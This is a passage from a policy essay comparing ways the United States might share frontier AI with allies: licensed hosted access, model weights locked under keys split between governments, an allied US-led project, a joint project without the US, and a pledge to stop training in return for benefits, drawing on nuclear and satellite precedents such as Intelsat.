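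| Joint project without the United States | The members | A member leaves, or Washington withholds chips | Money and some American goodwill | Deterrence, if American help fails | Lasting alignment, selectivity, a tolerable transition |
| Restraint in return for benefits | The states that keep training | The ally resumes training, or the providers stop the benefits | Its own frontier models | Safe custody, a tolerable transition | Deterrence |

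### Hosted access under licence

A supplier can make a licence more or less generous. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, a post about how Washington might trade the benefits of AI for cooperation, lists several terms a supplier can vary, including how fast the model runs, how closely the supplier monitors it, and how many generations it is behind the newest one. The post suggests that models one to three generations old could still be better than anything on public sale.

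That looks doubtful for cyber defence in 2026. Anthropic announced three Mythos models between April and September, so an ally kept two releases behind would have had a model about five months old. The best open-weight models were about as far behind, so the ally could have downloaded something nearly as good, which no supplier could take away.

Hosted access is risky for an ally because the supplier can end it overnight. A notice period would reduce the harm. If an ally needs 60 days to move to another supplier and loses €5 million for each day without a model, a sudden cut-off costs it €300 million. With 30 days' notice the loss falls to €150 million, and with 60 days' notice it falls to zero.

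However, a company cannot guarantee continued access, because its government may forbid it, as the June directive showed. The guarantee would have to come from the US government. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests formal treaties and escrow, in which a government deposits something valuable with a third party and forfeits it if it breaks the agreement. A deposit would deter a cut-off over a trade dispute, but probably not one that a president thought necessary for national security.

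### Weights under two keys

NATO offers a precedent for keeping a dangerous capability on an ally's soil without handing it over. From 1959 to 1963 Britain hosted 60 American Thor missiles, and a launch required a British and an American officer to turn separate keys. Today the United States keeps roughly 100 nuclear bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Türkiye. American personnel guard the bombs, and in most of these countries the host's pilots train to drop them. The United States can prevent their use by withholding the codes, and the host can refuse to fly the mission.

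Early controls were poor. In 1960 Harold Agnew, a scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited a NATO base and saw German aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs. One young American sentry was guarding them. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links, for the weapons in Europe.

The arrangement has lasted because the hosts have a say in NATO's nuclear planning without paying for their own weapons, while Washington keeps the final decision. One weakness remains, which is that the hosts physically control the bases. After the failed coup in Türkiye in July 2016, the authorities arrested the Turkish commander of Incirlik air base, which stores American bombs, and the base had no outside electricity for about a week.

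The nearest equivalent of a two-key system for model weights is an encryption key divided between governments. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7. The line y = 7 + 3x crosses the vertical axis at 7. Britain receives one point on the line, (1, 10), and Japan receives another, (2, 13). Many lines pass through either point, so neither government can work out the key alone. Only one line passes through both, so together they can recover it. Real systems use a kind of arithmetic in which a single point reveals nothing about the key. A curve with more bends would require more governments to cooperate.

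Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes dividing the weights among nine founding governments so that unlocking the weights requires agreement from two-thirds, or six. To see why this might work better than requiring both of two governments to agree, suppose each government has an 80% chance of agreeing in an emergency and a 10% chance of losing its part to a rival.

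| Rule | Chance that the owners can unlock the weights | Chance that a rival can |
|---|---|---|
| One government holds the key | 80% | 10% |
| Two governments must agree | 64% | 1% |
| Any six of nine must agree | 91% | Under 0.01% |

The third rule is better on both counts, provided that the governments decide independently and do not all store their parts in the same badly designed device. It also allows six allies to unlock the weights without the United States. Washington might reject it for that reason, though it is the only version that protects the allies if the United States cuts off their access.

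Divided keys protect a model's weights much better in storage than in use. A bomb leaves its owner's control once, when somebody drops it, but once governments agree to use a model, its weights have to be unlocked whenever it runs. Whoever has the machine may then be able to copy them, since people with physical access have already defeated the protection built into several leading chips.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, likens the transfer of model weights to the supply of fuel from a central enrichment plant to inspected power stations. Licensed companies or agencies in each country would receive the model, and monitors would check that they did not copy it or train it to do dangerous things. The analogy is imperfect because a power station uses up its fuel and inspectors can account for what is left, whereas running a model does not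 use up its weights, which can still be copied in full.

Two governments could instead each hold half of the model. Developers already spread large models over many machines, and a request has to pass through every part to produce each fragment of text. With one half in Virginia and the other in London, a round trip takes about 75 milliseconds, which limits each request to about 13 fragments a second. Either government could stop the model by switching off its half. An enemy could also stop it by cutting the cables, so an ally that wanted its own copy for wartime would lose the main benefit of having one.

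A two-key lock might still suit a reserve copy of a model that stayed locked in peacetime. If the ally had to open it during a war, the risk of the ally stealing the model would be a small worry compared with a failing power grid. The partners would have to replace the stored copy every few months to keep it near the frontier.

### An American project with allied partners

Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies build frontier models together with private companies. His closest precedent is the F-35 fighter programme, in which partner countries received contracts, technology and aircraft according to how much money they contributed. Allies would contribute more than money to an AI programme, since the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan supply much of the chip industry, and Britain and Canada have many AI researchers.

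The US government would make the decisions. Its partners could raise concerns or leave, rights that Belfield, borrowing from the economist Albert Hirschman, calls "voice" and "exit". These rights protect partners less if Washington can also expel them. In 2019 it removed Türkiye from the F-35 programme for buying Russian air-defence missiles, although Türkiye had already paid about $1.4 billion for aircraft it never received.

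Belfield ranks an allied project against a private one and a purely American one on seven criteria. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and the risk of war, second on security and last on feasibility. He argues, among other reasons, that a rival would fear a surprise attack less because Washington would struggle to persuade several governments to join one in secret. This is only partly convincing, because if Washington just has to consult its partners, it could attack without telling them.

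Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network, gave its members a stronger position. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Hadshar, 2025), written with William MacAskill, describes Intelsat's interim rules of 1964. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. But 14 kinds of important decision also needed the support of other members with 12.5% of the votes. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of disagreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such decisions but not block them forever.

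The members reached these terms quickly because the United States promised to renegotiate them. It kept the promise, and from 1973 the rules capped its share at 40%. Intelsat had already covered every inhabited continent in time to broadcast the 1969 moon landing. Intelsat later faced competition from regional satellites and undersea cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

Forethought proposes adapting these rules to a joint AGI project. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle routine matters alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and six of the nine founding members. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, and every founding government would have access to kill switches, in case Washington tried to take over the project after it succeeded. The switches would protect the allies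 but make the project easier to disrupt. If each of nine governments had a 2% chance per year of stopping the work over a dispute, the chance of at least one stoppage would be 17% a year.

The United States joined Intelsat although it could have built the network alone. Hadshar explains that it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and needed other countries to allow ground stations. She thinks Washington needs allies even more for AI, because of the chip industry. The comparison is weaker on security because armed forces set up separate satellite systems, so Intelsat's members could share a mainly commercial network without sharing military power. Countries that jointly built a frontier model would share its military capabilities as well as its commercial ones.

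The Multilateral Force is the more discouraging precedent. In the early 1960s the United States proposed a NATO fleet of 25 surface ships carrying 200 nuclear missiles. Each ship would have a crew drawn from several countries, and Washington would keep a veto over firing. The United States hoped to give West Germany a share in nuclear defence without West Germany building its own bomb. Sailors from several NATO countries did run an American destroyer together for more than a year, which showed that mixed crews were feasible.

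The plan for a shared NATO missile fleet failed for political reasons. France opposed it, Britain doubted it, and the Soviet Union objected to giving West Germany any access to nuclear weapons. Allies would also have paid for expensive ships without gaining the power to fire the missiles. President Johnson stopped pressing for the fleet at the end of 1964, and NATO later set up a Nuclear Planning Group, which gave West Germany a regular say in nuclear policy at much lower cost.

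Intelsat's members could use it for telephone calls every day, whereas the fleet's members would have owned part of a weapon they hoped never to use. A joint AI project would be closer to Intelsat in this respect, as long as members could use the models freely in peacetime. If Washington held back the strongest versions, as it did in 2026, partners might soon feel that they were paying for something that belonged to the United States.

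American officials would probably object first to the risk of spying. Belfield concedes that the British scientist Klaus Fuchs "haunts these concerns". He replies that Washington already shares very sensitive intelligence with allies, and that it could keep the computers on American soil with its own agencies guarding them. Under the strictest security, staff might have to leave their phones outside, work in windowless rooms and ask permission to attend conferences abroad, and some of the best researchers would refuse.

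### A joint project without the United States

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that middle-sized countries should build frontier models together. It calls them "bridge powers", states that have real strengths in AI but are too small to stay at the frontier alone. The term covers more than American allies. India would fit, and a former scientific adviser to its government is one of the paper's 29 authors.

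Without such a project, they write, a country has to either rely on foreign models that their owners may restrict, or use less AI and fall behind. National projects would be expensive and duplicate one another's work. In a partnership, members would contribute money, computing, data or staff. Professional managers would run the project under government oversight, so the project would not have to wait for every member to agree on every step.

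The United States has far more computing power than the rest of the G7. In October 2025 the other six countries had the equivalent of about 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while China had 231,000 and the United States had 1,079,000. Five planned European "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each would add half a million by 2027, about half of what the United States had two years earlier, and other users will also want those chips.

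Money is less of an obstacle, at least for a single attempt. Abecassis and colleagues project that in 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the computers for it $20.6 billion. Ten countries splitting the total would each pay about $2.7 billion. The authors warn that these projections are unreliable. Leading companies also carry out several such projects a year. Abecassis and colleagues note that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, though that figure includes people who now have very well-paid jobs in California.

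Abecassis and colleagues argue against these countries relying on open-weight models, because licences can forbid military use and governments will probably stop companies from publishing weights once the models become dangerous enough. In 2026, companies were still publishing weights that were only months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, so free models remained the cheaper choice. If Beijing restricted publication, relying on them would look much worse, and a country that had waited to build an alternative would need years to do so.

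The project would also depend on the United States, the country it was meant to replace. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in their notes that their plan assumes continued access to computing hardware, much of it sold by American companies. Belfield regards a project without the United States as second best, partly because Washington could threaten to stop defending Japan or South Korea. He thinks it may be most useful as a bargaining tool, since a believable alternative would give Washington a reason to let its allies into an American project.

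Britain's nuclear history supports him. Congress ended nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, although British scientists had helped to build the first bomb. Britain then developed its own bomb, tested it in 1952, and tested thermonuclear weapons in 1957. In 1958 Congress allowed the US government to share weapon designs with allies that had made "substantial progress" on their own. Only Britain qualified, and the two governments signed an agreement that July.

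The 1958 US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement is still in force, and in 2024 the two countries removed the expiry date from the part that covers transfers of materials and equipment. Each side contributes something the other values. Britain builds its own warheads and submarines, and its prime minister can order a launch without American permission. But it draws its missiles from a stock shared with the US Navy, so an American withdrawal would weaken Britain's nuclear force over months or years, rather than disable it overnight. Britain learned the danger of such dependence in 1962, when the United States cancelled the Skybolt missile it was relying on, and Britain got the Polaris missile instead only after a tense summit.

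France received help later and in secret. By the early 1970s it had tested atomic and hydrogen bombs without American help, and the Nixon administration decided that better French weapons would serve American interests. The political scientist Richard Ullman revealed in 1989 how American officials had worked around the law against sharing designs. French scientists described their plans, and the Americans told them whether they were on the right track, a method known as "negative guidance". The arrangement lasted because it spared France from admitting that it needed the United States and left the Americans free to stop at any time, although they gained no control over French weapons in return.

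In both cases the United States helped after its ally had already succeeded, which suggests that an allied AI laboratory would get more from Washington if it had already built a good model than if it only made a good case for help. But Britain waited 12 years, and France waited until more than a decade after its first test. AI models change so fast that an ally on the same schedule would spend most of that time with worse systems than its rivals.

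### Restraint in exchange for benefits

Allies could instead agree not to train frontier models in return for some of the gains from other countries' models. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement whose members would regulate dangerous AI at home, share the benefits of safe AI, and keep the most dangerous systems from states outside the agreement. The benefits might be cheap access to models, reserved computing capacity or cash. A member that broke the rules could lose its supply of advanced chips.

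In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) describe a similar club, which they call NPT+ after the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. A few powers would keep the technology, agree on rules for its use and compensate everyone else. They think this club is easier to create than a treaty that limits the great powers, because it protects those powers' advantage. It also needs less intrusive checks, since tracking what crosses a border is easier than inspecting what happens inside a country.

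The club would work best if states could benefit from the technology without possessing it, and hosted access makes this more realistic for AI than for many other technologies. Chips are a bigger problem, because an economy such as Poland's may need the same chips that could train a frontier model.

Compensation could also be small. Forethought would reserve 10% of the equity in its international project for all countries that stop training frontier models, half of it in equal shares and half by population. If all 193 members of the United Nations qualified, Poland would receive about 0.05%. That would be worth $5 billion if the project were worth $10 trillion, which is too little to replace an AI industry.

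Each side has reason to fear that the other will cheat. O'Keefe worries that recipients might collect chips or model weights and then leave the agreement. Washington can avoid this by offering only benefits it can withdraw, such as hosted access. But *Sharing the AI Windfall* points out that a country with a decisive lead in AI could break its promises with few consequences. An ally that had closed its laboratories would then have nothing to bargain with, and the first benefits it lost would be those Washington could withdraw.

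A partial answer is to move in small steps that either side can reverse. The ally could pause its training programme but keep its researchers and chips, so that it could restart if the benefits stopped. This resembles Stafford and Trager's finding that a leader keeps its word when the laggard can still return to the race. The threat to restart weakens as researchers move abroad and chips age, so the ally would have to keep paying for a programme it was not using.

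The club also depends on its strongest members to enforce the rules, but Emery-Xu and colleagues note that great powers tend to overlook violations by their friends. Washington did this with Israel. Pressure to sell also grows when the danger seems to recede. After the Cold War, a looser arrangement replaced the strict Western committee on exports to communist countries. An ally might reasonably expect Washington to grant another friend an exception, and ask for one first.

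### What governments had adopted by late 2026

Hosted access is the only one of the five ways of sharing that allied governments use widely. Neither the European Union's cybersecurity agency nor AISI is known to have a public guarantee that it will be told before its access is cut off.

Companies have begun to offer something like custody by letting customers run models on their own premises. In 2025 Google started selling versions of its Gemini models that run on isolated servers at the customer's site, and Singapore's government was among the first users. NATO's communications agency also bought Google's isolated cloud system that year. These are commercial products that use encryption to protect the weights. No government has announced that it shares the keys to a restricted model such as Mythos 5 with an ally.

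The US-led project remains a proposal. In July 2025, CNAS suggested that the United States use AUKUS, its security partnership with Australia and Britain, to make those two countries trusted partners in frontier AI. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, June 2026) called on democracies to build AI infrastructure together while they still had a chance to pull ahead. Pax Silica concerns supply chains and does not involve training models.

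Europe has funded some of the groundwork for a project without the United States. Abecassis and colleagues count more than €20 billion in EU commitments to computing centres, though the centres will serve many users and there is no joint frontier model to train on them. A European pilot scheme for AI in science, which its supporters compare to the physics laboratory CERN, began in November 2025 with €107 million, about 2% of what a single leading training run may cost in 2028.

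No ally has publicly agreed to give up training frontier models in return for a share of the benefits. Few have a programme large enough to give Washington a reason to offer such a deal.
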